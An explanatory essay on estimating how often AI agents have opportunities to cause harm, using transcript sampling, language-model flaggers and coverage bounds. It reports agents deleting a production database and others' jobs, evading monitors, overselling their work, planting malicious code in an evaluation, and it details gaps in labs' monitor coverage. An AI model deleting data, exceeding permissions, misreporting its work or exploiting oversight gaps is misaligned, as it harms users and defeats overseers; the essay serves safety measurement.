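# Sampling AI agent transcripts to estimate how often agents get the chance to do harm

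## Why count opportunities, and why sample to do it

Transcript sampling estimates how often AI agents, in ordinary use, reach a point where they could do serious harm. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. An episode is one piece of an agent's work, from the user's request to the agent's last action. Its transcript, which many papers call a trajectory, is the written record of the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's reasoning if the developer logs it.

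In most episodes, the agent never comes near anything it could badly damage. A small share contain an opportunity, meaning a point at which the agent could have taken a specified harmful action, whether or not it did. The opportunity rate is the share of episodes with at least one opportunity. Measuring it requires reading transcripts, and people can read only a small fraction of them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports, based on Anthropic's disclosures, that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and that people read about 50. Further automated filtering selects those 50 from the flagged transcripts, so they provide no information about the unflagged ones. Estimating the opportunity rate across all episodes requires a sample in which every episode had a known chance of selection.

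### Three counts and one identity

In July 2025 a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a public catalogue that includes the case. Three counts apply to events of this kind. The first is the number of episodes in which an agent could have deleted a database against its instructions, because it had the necessary credentials and commands. The second is the number in which it did so, and the third is the number in which somebody lost data. The third will usually be the smallest, because a backup can undo a deletion.

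A transcript is good evidence of opportunities and actions but weaker evidence of harm. Anthropic's engineering guidance on agent evaluations gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight. The reservation exists only if it is in the airline's database, which the transcript may not show.

Hospitals have recorded opportunities separately from actions for years. *Impact of WHO multimodal strategy on hand hygiene in a Tunisian hospital* uses an audit method in which an observer records an opportunity whenever a healthcare worker has a reason to clean their hands, such as being about to touch a patient, and then marks whether they did it. If the audit counted only missed cleanings, a ward where staff seldom touch patients would look careful even if its staff missed most of their opportunities.

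For agents, the relation between the counts is a line of arithmetic:

incident rate = opportunity rate × conditional propensity

The incident rate is the share of episodes in which the agent takes the harmful action. It equals the opportunity rate, which is the share of episodes that contain an opportunity, times the conditional propensity, which is the probability that the agent takes the action given an opportunity. This holds because an agent cannot take an action it never had the chance to take. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains an opportunity and the agent takes it 2% of the time. The incident rate is then 0.001 × 0.02, or 20 episodes per million. An agent with opportunities in one episode in 100 and a propensity of 0.2% has the same incident rate, but narrowing its permissions would prevent many of its incidents by removing opportunities. The agent with the 2% propensity is more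 worrying, because moving it to a job with ten times the opportunities would produce ten times the incidents with no change in the model. An operator that sees no incidents needs the opportunity rate to tell whether the agent behaved well or rarely had the chance to do harm.

When an episode contains several opportunities, as a long task may, the propensity in the identity has to be the chance that the agent takes at least one of them. An agent that takes each opportunity 2% of the time, independently, will act in 9.6% of the episodes that contain five. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the general point that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions.

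Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose a version of the same multiplication for chatbots. They multiply the share of harmful test requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate and toxicity, a gap of about two to one. Requests about self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries, and requests in the hate category made up 0.14%. Multiplying the rates widens the gap to about six to one, with roughly 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. The calculation assumes that the model fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's, which may not be true. Even so, it shows how much comparing categories by test scores alone can mislead about exposure.

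### Why existing evidence does not supply the opportunity rate

A list of known incidents can't show how often agents get the chance to do harm. The Agent Incident Registry holds 487 records of public disclosures from 2022 to 2026, and Kumar and colleagues write that no count in their paper estimates incidence or prevalence. Nobody knows the total number of agent runs from which these incidents came. Public reports also seldom include cases where controls worked, so the registry leaves out almost all the opportunities that agents passed up.

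Even proportions within the registry depend on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence. Most of the rest were demonstrations that harm was possible. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources, the share with realized harm rose to 40%. The registry's compilers disclose that they work for a company that sells agent-security products. Their disclaimer runs against that commercial interest, which makes it easier to believe. They also note that NASA's voluntary aviation safety reports have the same limitation and cannot be used to estimate how often events happen in total.

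METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Its staff picked 18 of these from METR's own capability tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick review. The rest come mostly from public reporting, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

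The denominator problem came up earlier with self-driving cars. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a fleet driving more miles, or harder ones, has more chances to crash, so a raw crash count reflects both how the system behaves and how much risk it was exposed to. Miles are a workable measure of exposure for cars, but the number of episodes is only a rough measure for agents, because an agent that formats spreadsheets and one that administers servers can complete the same number of episodes with very different chances to do damage.

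Researchers who work from a defined set of transcripts have a denominator, but so far they have mostly used it to measure how often agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real coding sessions, which a language model judged against written rubrics. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion, where the agent weakened a review or monitoring process without permission. The study does not report how many sessions had such a process to evade, so this incident rate could reflect many opportunities that agents seldom took or few opportunities that they often took.

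Deployment simulation has the same limitation. In this technique, researchers take real past conversations and have a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses it to predict directly how often the new model will misbehave. The prediction is useful to a developer about to release a model, but it is the product of opportunity rate and propensity, and researchers can't work out either one from the product alone.

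Propensity tests go wrong in the other direction, because the tester creates the opportunity. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of what OpenAI's models might try "when given the opportunity", and explicitly sets aside how likely such opportunities are in the real world. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought, found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times more water per person than slums, and emailed the press. The automated auditor running the scenario had planted a file of press contacts in the output of one of the model's tools. Such a scenario can't show how often a deployed agent comes across a scandal and a list of journalists at the same time. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studies unsafe behaviour in much more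 ordinary situations, after harmless errors such as a missing file or an inaccessible webpage, but it too covers only what happens once an error has occurred.

The remaining source is observation of real traffic, which laboratories now use as a measure of alignment in its own right. In a December 2026 post, OpenAI says it invests in fixed evaluations, the study of behaviour in production environments, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. It acknowledges that production measurements depend on which tasks the models are given and what the monitors can detect, and that rare failures may appear only after prolonged observation. It also reports that some models tend to guess what a test is looking for, and that these models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. A propensity measured in the laboratory may therefore not be the right number to multiply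 by an opportunity rate measured in production.

The nearest public figure to an opportunity rate comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most irreversible actions do no harm, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, labelled the calls without humans checking the underlying data, because of privacy limits. The bigger problem is that the figure is per tool call, because Anthropic could not link customers' requests into whole sessions. If every episode had 50 calls, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of episodes would contain at least one irreversible call. Real calls are not independent, so we would need to know how the irreversible ones cluster to convert a share of calls into a share of episodes.

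### The statistical terms

The opportunity rate is a prevalence, meaning the share of a population that has some property. A flagger is a language-model classifier that reads a transcript and gives it a score or a yes/no flag for human review. The standard names for its errors are easiest to understand with small numbers. Suppose 10 of 1,000 episodes contain an opportunity, and the flagger flags 30 episodes, including 8 of those 10.

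- Precision is the share of flagged episodes that really contain an opportunity: 8 of 30, or 27%.
- Recall is the share of episodes containing an opportunity that the flagger flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of episodes without an opportunity that the flagger wrongly flags: 22 of 990, or 2.2%.

Even with a false positive rate of only 2.2%, nearly three flags in four are wrong, because episodes without an opportunity outnumber those with one by 99 to 1. The share of wrong flags rises as opportunities become rarer. The flagger also raised 30 flags where there were 10 opportunities, so the share of flagged episodes is a poor estimate of the prevalence.

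A confidence interval is a range, calculated from a sample, that indicates how far off the estimate might be because of chance differences between samples. If the sampling were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for this sampling error, so a reviewer who consistently misreads transcripts will shift the whole interval.

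### A month of traffic

A company's agent might complete 1,000,000 episodes in a month, of which its reviewers can read 2,000. The simplest plan is a simple random sample, which gives every episode the same chance of selection and needs no flagger. However, it catches few opportunities for harm when they are rare. If 0.1% of episodes contain one, a sample of 2,000 will include about two such episodes on average, with a 13.5% chance of including none.

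If the reviewers do find exactly two opportunities, the estimate is 0.1%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.01% to 0.36%, or roughly 120 to 3,600 episodes for the month. A company could hardly plan around a range that wide. The reviewers would have to read 100,000 transcripts, fifty times what they can manage, to expect 100 opportunities, which is enough to bring the typical error down to about a tenth of the estimate.

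A flagger can read all million. In this company's case its scores divide the month into three groups:

| Group | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 |
| Unflagged, raised score | 90,000 |
| Unflagged, low score | 900,000 |

A simple random sample of 2,000 episodes, drawn without regard to score, would include on average 1,800 low-score episodes and only 20 flagged ones. Reviewing 2,000 flagged episodes instead would give a good estimate of the flagger's precision but leave the 990,000 unflagged episodes unexamined. That gap is serious because each opportunity per thousand low-score episodes adds 900 to the month's total.

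## Deciding what counts as an opportunity and which transcripts can be drawn

Before its reviewers read any transcripts, the company has to write down what they are looking for, what they will count, and which episodes can be sampled. These decisions can change the result much more than sampling error can. Nearly every coding episode contains an opportunity under a loose definition, but only three in a thousand may contain one under a strict definition.

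### Four tests for an opportunity

A usable definition of an opportunity starts from a specific harm, such as destroying production data (the live data a business runs on). Reviewers can usually agree on whether an agent could have done that, but they will disagree about what counts as "serious harm". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists destroying things, exposing sensitive data and exceeding permissions as examples of improper actions. Destroyed data and exposed data are harms that a reviewer can look for. Exceeding permissions can accompany any harm, so it works better as one of the tests for an opportunity.

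Once the company has named a harm, an episode contains an opportunity if some step in it passes these tests:

1. Access: the agent held a tool or permission able to cause the harm.
2. Feasibility: the agent could have carried out the act at that step.
3. Authorisation: the act would have exceeded what the user or the operator (the business that deploys the agent) had authorised.
4. Reason, for a narrower count: something gave the agent a reason to do it.

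A step counts as an opportunity only if it passes every test. An agent that could reach the production database at step 5, lost the connection, and found a reason to delete records at step 40 never had access and a reason at the same time.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in a billing program. The agent has a shell, a tool for running commands on a computer, so it has access from the start. At step 12 it opens a configuration file containing the password to the production database. From then on it could erase the customer records with a single command, so the act is feasible, and nobody has asked for it. At step 20 the agent finds that some old customer records are making the test fail, which gives it a reason to erase them. It works on a temporary copy instead and repairs the program, so the episode contains an opportunity but no incident. If the file had held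 only the password to a disposable test database, the episode would not have contained an opportunity, because the agent could not feasibly have erased the customer records.

An email episode needs a different named harm, such as sending confidential information to an outsider. Suppose the user asks the agent to arrange a meeting with a supplier. The agent can read the whole mailbox and send messages, so it has access. While looking for a free afternoon, it opens an internal thread that gives the highest price the user's company would pay this supplier. It could include that figure in its reply, though the user authorised it only to agree a time. Whether it had a reason to disclose the figure depends on what the supplier wrote. A request to confirm the budget would give it one, as would an instruction to the agent hidden in the supplier's message. If the supplier wrote only about dates, the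 episode meets the conditions for access, feasibility and authorisation but not the one for reason.

Reviewers will probably disagree most about whether a harm was feasible, because a capable agent with a shell could eventually do almost anything. One workable rule is to count an episode as an opportunity only if the reviewer can write down a single tool call (one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) that would have done the harm using only information the agent already had. Without such a rule, almost every email episode would count, since the agent could always have looked for something confidential to send.

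The single-call rule suits deletions and leaks but works badly for harms that take many steps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, describes one such harm from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent picked an open-source project, registered accounts, submitted a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside it, and used a second account to approve the change. No single call could have done this at the outset, so under the single-call rule the opportunity appears only near the end, after the agent has created it. The opportunity rate would then partly measure the agent's inclination to attack. For such harms, the definition should instead count starting conditions, such as open internet access and the ability to create accounts.

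Reviewers also need a written rule for whether an episode counts as an opportunity when the user had to approve the agent's actions. If the user must approve each command, the agent could not have deleted the database alone, but users can approve commands without reading them closely. The choice affects many episodes. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Instead of choosing a rule in advance, reviewers can record whether each episode required approval and report the rate with and without the episodes that did.

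Reviewers should judge authorisation by what the user had said before the agent acted, because later approval, such as "fine, no harm done", is not prior authorisation. An act that the operator has forbidden exceeds the agent's authorisation even if the user requests it. It also helps to record each opportunity before recording what the agent did with it, because reviewers otherwise tend to overlook opportunities that agents passed up. The research organisation Transluce uses a similar order, having its automated judge first determine whether any check applied.

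### How far the tests move the rate

These invented figures show how the count might shrink as reviewers apply each test in turn to 1,000 coding episodes. The named harm is destroying production data.

| Condition | Episodes that remain |
|---|---|
| The agent had a shell or another tool able to delete data | 950 |
| One call could have destroyed production data | 40 |
| Nobody had authorised the act | 36 |
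| Something gave the agent a reason to do it | 3 |

The rate falls from 95% to 0.3%. Feasibility accounts for most of the early drop, because most coding agents work on copies of a program and can't reach live data. Authorisation removes only four episodes, in which the user had asked the agent to retire a whole database. It would remove more if the agent's regular job were clearing out old data.

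Adding tests raises the conditional propensity, even when the agent and its incidents stay the same. Suppose that this agent destroys production data in 3 episodes per 100,000, always in episodes that pass all four tests. Its propensity is then about 1 in 32,000 if the company counts every episode with a suitable tool, 1 in 1,200 if it applies the tests for access, feasibility and authorisation, and 1 in 100 if it also requires a reason. A propensity therefore means little without the definition of opportunity used to calculate it, and multiplying it by an opportunity rate based on a different definition gives a meaningless result.

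The reason test makes the count more informative but less safe. Criminal investigators look for means, motive and opportunity, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies that framework to AI agents working inside four developers. But a transcript can reveal only the motives that leave traces in it. The agent may have had an unstated aim, or it may have had no motive and made a mistake. In an episode that ai.rud.is recounts from the August report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster, and an agent working under it deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs. If so, it had no reason to delete anyone else's, and a count that required a reason would leave out an episode in which damage occurred.

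That would also break the identity between the rates, which holds only if every incident falls inside an episode that counts as an opportunity. The company in the worked example therefore counts an episode as an opportunity if it meets the criteria for access, feasibility and authorisation, and its reviewers note separately whether the agent had a reason.

### Tool calls, turns, episodes or users

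The company could report the share of tool calls, turns, episodes or users with an opportunity. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, stops to ask a question or is interrupted.

For its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build products on its models. Claude read each call in context, including the conversation so far, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

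Most calls were low-risk, and nearly half were for software engineering. The riskier groups included calls to retrieve patients' medical records (average risk 4.4) and to release bug fixes to live web applications (3.6). Calls to build hidden code for stealing access keys averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Claude labelled 80% of calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having some human involvement. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. In manual checks, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so these shares are upper bounds. The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions comes from the same labelling.

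That 0.8% is a share of actions that agents took, but an agent may have an opportunity to do harm without doing anything unusual. When the coding agent in the billing example reads another file after finding the database password, the call looks harmless, but the agent could have erased the customer records instead. An email that a user asked the agent to send is irreversible but fully authorised. The opportunity rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.8%, even if both were shares of tool calls.

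Anthropic's scores also have no fixed criteria for each level. Claude assigned them using its general judgment, which let the scoring account for risks that nobody had listed. Anthropic advises using the scores to compare actions rather than treating any single score as an absolute measure. A reviewer counting opportunities, however, has to give a yes-or-no answer that a second reviewer could reproduce.

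The study lists several limits, most of which apply to any study that samples individual calls. Because the researchers could not link calls into sessions, deployments that make many calls in sequence are over-represented. They also could not tell real use from tests, and several of the riskiest groups appeared to be security evaluations. Despite the privacy limits, staff validated some of Claude's labels against internal data. The analysis also dropped any group of actions with too few calls or customers, which is a reasonable privacy protection but could hide rare and unusual deployments.

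The choice of unit can greatly affect how often long episodes are sampled. Suppose an agent completes 100 episodes, of which 90 have 10 calls each and 10 have 110 calls each. The long episodes are 10% of the episodes but contain 1,100 of the 2,000 calls, so a call drawn at random comes from a long episode 55% of the time.

Suppose that in one long episode the agent reads a production password at its tenth call and could misuse it at each of the next 100 calls. Opportunities are then present at 5% of calls and in 1% of episodes. If instead the agent reaches production data just before its last call in ten of the short episodes, opportunities are present at 0.5% of calls and in 10% of episodes. The opportunity rate is therefore ten times higher in the first case than in the second when counted by calls, but ten times lower when counted by episodes.

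Turns are easy to identify but vary widely in length. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. A single turn can also lack the context needed to interpret it. For example, a reader may need to see a harmless request to understand why a command ten turns later was unauthorised. OpenAI added monitoring of whole trajectories after a model built for long tasks misbehaved in ways that its earlier tests had missed.

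Counting users instead measures how many customers were exposed. A later study of Claude Code by Anthropic covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each. Someone who works with an agent every day is much more likely to encounter an opportunity than someone who tries it once, so the share of users exposed grows with heavier use even if the agent's work stays the same. Some harms, however, require looking beyond a single episode. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic gives this as a reason for keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because the requests in a hacking campaign may each look harmless, and it caught several real attacks only by looking across many requests.

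The episode is the best default unit. It contains the request that determines what the agent was authorised to do, a reviewer can read it in full, and the incident rate in the identity is already a share of episodes. Episodes from the same user tend to be similar, which affects the confidence interval but not the choice of unit. The company should publish the typical length of its episodes beside the rate, because longer tasks would raise the share of episodes containing an opportunity even if the agent's permissions stayed the same.

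Some agents run indefinitely, so no user request or final action marks where an episode starts or ends. One group of agents in Anthropic's study, with an average autonomy of 8.0, checked the health of computer systems at regular intervals. The company can divide such work into episodes at each scheduled check or at midnight, provided it chooses the rule before sampling and keeps to it. Dividing the work by hour instead of by day would multiply the number of episodes by 24 and change the rate.

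### Which episodes can reach a reviewer

The sampling frame is the list of episodes the company can draw from, in this case the million it recorded. An episode missing from the list cannot be selected, and no weighting of the others can recover it.

Unlogged use is the most obvious gap. Anthropic did not log the AI use of the employee whose agents deleted the jobs, and automated monitoring did not cover it either. Staff found out because the jobs were missing, and without a record Anthropic cannot confirm its belief that the deletion was a mistake. A list compiled from the logs would have omitted both the opportunity and the incident. A company can look for such gaps by comparing its transcripts with an independent total, such as one from billing records, because the model provider charges for every request whether or not anyone keeps the transcript.

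Privacy exclusions remove whole groups of customers. Some customers pay for a service that stores none of their data, and if hospitals and banks are more likely than others to do so, the remaining transcripts will under-represent agents that handle sensitive records. In other cases, software is allowed to process a transcript but people aren't allowed to read it. A flagger could score these episodes, but nobody could confirm the scores, so the episodes belong outside the sampling frame for human review. The company should report the number of these episodes separately.

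Red-team exercises, in which staff or contractors deliberately provoke an agent, by contrast inflate the count because testers plant opportunities in them. If 0.1% of the company's million episodes contain a genuine opportunity, that is 1,000 episodes, and 500 exercises left in the data would raise the count by half. The company should remove known test accounts before it samples and have reviewers mark any exercises that remain. It should still study its tests separately, because they can do real damage. ai.rud.is reports that the UK institute ran one challenge 122 times and that in ten of those runs the agents acted against real targets on the live internet.

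Subagents, which a main agent starts to do part of its work, often leave transcripts of their own, so an episode with three subagents may appear as four records. If only one of the four contains an opportunity, the rate per record is a quarter of the rate per episode. If the subagents' transcripts are missing, the opportunity may go uncounted. The agent that deleted the jobs was a subagent outside monitoring. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology publication, describes another case, at Anthropic, where an outside tester found in March that an error had left calls to subagents unreviewed. The company fixed the error within 24 hours. Each record needs an identifier that ties it to the main agent's episode. This includes records created when an agent in a long episode summarises its earlier work to free up memory and continues in what may look like a new transcript. OpenAI runs a check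 at those moments as well as at the end of each turn, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

A transcript that was never scored can also be mistaken for one that scored low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people used. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone checking that traffic for flags would have found none and might have concluded that it was safe. The company should check that the flagger scored the 900,000 episodes in its low-score group before relying on them.

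### What the laboratories disclosed in 2026

Several laboratories have described how much of their own staff's agent traffic they review. The most detailed account is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July. ai.rud.is reproduces these rates for its two automated monitors:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Extended-thinking output from common agent systems | All |
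| Extended-thinking output with signs of tool use | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, inconsistently |

In extended thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it answers. The rows for extended thinking belong to a monitor that reads only the model's output, and the other rows belong to a monitor that also reads the prompt. Roughly half of the text that agent systems handle reaches the second monitor.

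If the 0.2% of items reviewed are selected at random, every item has a known 1 in 500 chance of selection, and each reviewed item can stand for 500. The estimate will be noisy but unbiased. The 0.02% rate is harder to use because Anthropic applied it inconsistently, so nobody can say how many items each reviewed one represents. Missing logs are a different problem, because traffic that was never logged has no chance of being selected.

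The 0.2% is a share of traffic, not of episodes. If the monitor picks requests independently, it will read something from 18% of episodes with 100 requests, but from only 1% of episodes with five. When it does read from a 100-request episode, it will usually see only one request, which may not be the one that contained the opportunity. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

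These rates may be out of date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

OpenAI has reported much higher coverage, around 99.9% of internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*. IT Brief Australia reports that the remainder was mainly in bespoke or local setups. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research later found gaps in coverage. They estimated that the system was set up to monitor only 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. The two figures have different denominators, since the first covers coding traffic and the second covers traffic from agents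 running on the stronger models. By November, all internal deployments that use tools were monitored, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Diario TI reports that a prototype monitor at Google DeepMind reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents. The company has disclosed this count but not what share of all tasks it represents, so readers cannot tell how many tasks were left out.

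### Bounding the estimate when a tenth of the traffic is missing

Suppose the company finds from its billing records that its million transcripts cover only 90% of the month's work. Then about 111,000 more episodes left no transcript. A gap of that size is realistic, since Diario TI reports that about 10% of the OpenAI coding-agent traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026.

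The rate across all the traffic is a weighted average:

overall rate = 0.9 × rate in recorded traffic + 0.1 × rate in missing traffic

The reviewers can estimate the rate in recorded traffic. They know nothing about the rate in missing traffic except that it lies between 0% and 100%. If the recorded rate is 0.1%, different assumptions give these results:

| Missing episodes with an opportunity | Overall rate |
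|---|---|
| None | 0.09% |
| 0.1%, the same as recorded | 0.10% |
| 1%, ten times the recorded rate | 0.19% |
| All | 10.09% |

Without any assumptions, the bounds run from 0.09% to 10.09%, which is too wide to be useful. The lower bound stays close to the recorded rate because missing traffic can reduce the estimate by at most a tenth. The upper bound is far higher because opportunities are rare, so even a small block of unseen episodes could contain more of them than all the rest. Even with 99.9% coverage, the overall rate could be 0.2%, twice the recorded rate, if every missing episode contained an opportunity.

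To narrow the range, the company has to make and state an assumption about the missing episodes. Assuming they are typical is hard to defend. Local setups and unlogged accounts go unrecorded because they bypass the standard systems, and they may bypass the standard permission controls too. The subagents that deleted Anthropic's jobs were running with their permission checks switched off. If the company assumes that missing episodes are up to ten times as likely as recorded ones to contain an opportunity, the range is 0.09% to 0.19%. Readers who think ten is too low can substitute their own multiple.

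Sampling error widens the range further. If the 0.1% came from two opportunities in a simple random sample of 2,000, its 95% interval is about 0.01% to 0.36%. The overall rate would then be 0.01% at the low end if the missing traffic had no opportunities, and 0.69% at the high end if it had them at ten times the recorded rate.

Evidence about the missing traffic would be better than an assumption, and some of that traffic may survive on employees' own machines or in customers' logs. If the company could review a random 300 of the missing episodes, in addition to its 2,000 reviews, and found no opportunities, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate among the missing episodes was below about 1%. Data would then support the 0.19% in the table. However, the 300 would have to be chosen at random, and the employees who most readily hand over their logs may not be the ones who switched off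 the permission checks.

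## Flagging candidate episodes with a language model

In the worked example, a flagger reads all one million of the month's episodes, and the company's reviewers read 2,000. Building a flagger requires a language model, a rubric that defines what to look for, and software that feeds in the transcripts and stores the results. Most published flaggers look for misbehaviour, so they are poor templates for a flagger that has to find opportunities to do harm.

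### Reading the agent's situation

A flagger written to find misconduct would miss the billing example, because the agent that found the production password did nothing wrong with it. The coding agent's propensity is 1 in 1,200, so even a perfect misconduct flagger would catch only one in every 1,200 opportunities. A propensity calculated from its flags would be 100%, because it flags only the episodes in which the agent acted.

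A rubric for opportunities therefore has to direct the model to the agent's permissions, the stakes and the checks in force. For the destruction of production data, it could list these questions:

1. What tools, credentials and permissions did the agent have, and at which step did it get each one?
2. What single tool call would have destroyed production data, using only information the agent already had?
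3. What had the user and the operator authorised before that step?
4. What checks were in force, such as a person who had to approve each command?
5. What did the agent do?

Writing out the tool call gives a human reviewer something specific to confirm or reject. The model answers the question about the agent's conduct last, as human reviewers do.

Transcripts often lack the information needed to answer these questions, because they show the calls the agent made but seldom the others its permissions would have allowed. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other organisations, recommends supplying context that may not be obvious from the transcript alone. For the company, that means attaching the agent's list of tools, what its credentials give it access to, its approval settings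 and a note of which databases are live. Otherwise the flagger's only evidence of whether a deletion would have mattered is a name like "billing-db-2".

### Writing the rubric and splitting long transcripts

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the drafting process with a flagger for refusals, which they built after agents did unexpectedly badly on a test of hacking skill. They started with a keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. They then defined four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and tried the definitions on ten transcripts and then on ten more. In some trials the grading model continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they made the context explicit in the prompt. In a later check against human labels, they found agents that had abandoned a task by declaring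 it unsolvable, and they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include them.

Changes like that last one belong in the rubric, because human reviewers have to apply the same definitions as the model. If the company tells only the model that read-only passwords don't count, the model and the reviewers will be measuring different things. The rubric also needs examples of what to reject. A configuration file with the password to a disposable test database is a good example because it looks so much like a file that should be flagged.

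Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input, so Dubois and colleagues advise splitting long transcripts into smaller pieces. Splitting works well for a signal that appears in one place, such as an error message, but an opportunity to do harm may be spread across the whole episode. Suppose the user sets limits at step 1, the agent reads a password at step 12, and it first connects to the live server at step 230. If the software cuts the transcript into pieces of 50 steps, no piece shows all three. Each piece should therefore begin with the user's request, the operator's instructions and a running list of the access the agent has gained so far. A general summary is riskier, because it might reduce step 12 to "checked the configuration" and leave out the password.

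A flagger for refusals can save money by reading only the agent's messages, but a flagger for chances to do harm also needs to read tool results, because that is where the password in the billing example appeared.

Splitting also makes long episodes more likely than short ones to be wrongly flagged. If the flagger wrongly flags 1% of pieces, independently, and the software flags any episode with at least one flagged piece, it will wrongly flag 2% of episodes with two pieces and 18% of those with twenty. One remedy is to have the model then read all the flagged passages from an episode together and give a single verdict on the episode.

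### From a verdict to a score

For each episode, the flagger should return a fixed set of fields that software can read: its reasoning, the relevant passage with its step number, a yes or no for each test, and an overall score. The reasoning should come before the verdict because, according to Dubois and colleagues, this makes confusion in the prompt easier to spot. They also recommend requiring a cited passage because models sometimes report content that clearly isn't in the transcript. A simple program can check that the cited passage appears there.

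The company could ask the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that an episode contains an opportunity for harm, and use that rating as the score. These ratings are often poorly calibrated, so far fewer than 80% of the episodes scored 80 might contain an opportunity. Models also tend to bunch their ratings at a few values. These flaws matter less when the score is used to help choose a sample, because it only has to rank likelier episodes above less likely ones.

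Two thresholds then divide the scores into the company's three groups. Lowering the upper threshold would catch more opportunities but also add more false flags. The company should fix the thresholds and the version of the flagger before it draws the sample, and rescore the whole month if it changes either.

Running the flagger several times on the same transcript shows which verdicts are unstable. An episode that gets a yes in three runs out of five is borderline, and a cluster of such cases usually indicates that the rubric is ambiguous. The repeats can be limited to the 90,000 episodes with a raised score, where four extra readings each would take 360,000 readings instead of the four million needed to cover every episode. Consistency doesn't prove accuracy, because a model that always mistakes a test database for a live one will give the same wrong answer five times. A model from a different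 developer is more likely to disagree with that answer, and using one also guards against the tendency of some models to favour output from their own family.

### Transluce's study of coding agents

Transluce's study of 8,600 real coding sessions shows how much these choices affect the result. The sessions came from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Besides monitor evasion, Transluce looked for overselling, where the agent tells the user its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports.

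To draft each rubric, the researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable a plain description of the behaviour, finished rubrics for unrelated behaviours, and annotated transcripts that contained the behaviour. They rewrote the draft by hand where needed, ran it on 100 randomly chosen sessions, spot-checked the cases marked severe, and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. Claude Opus 5 served as the judge.

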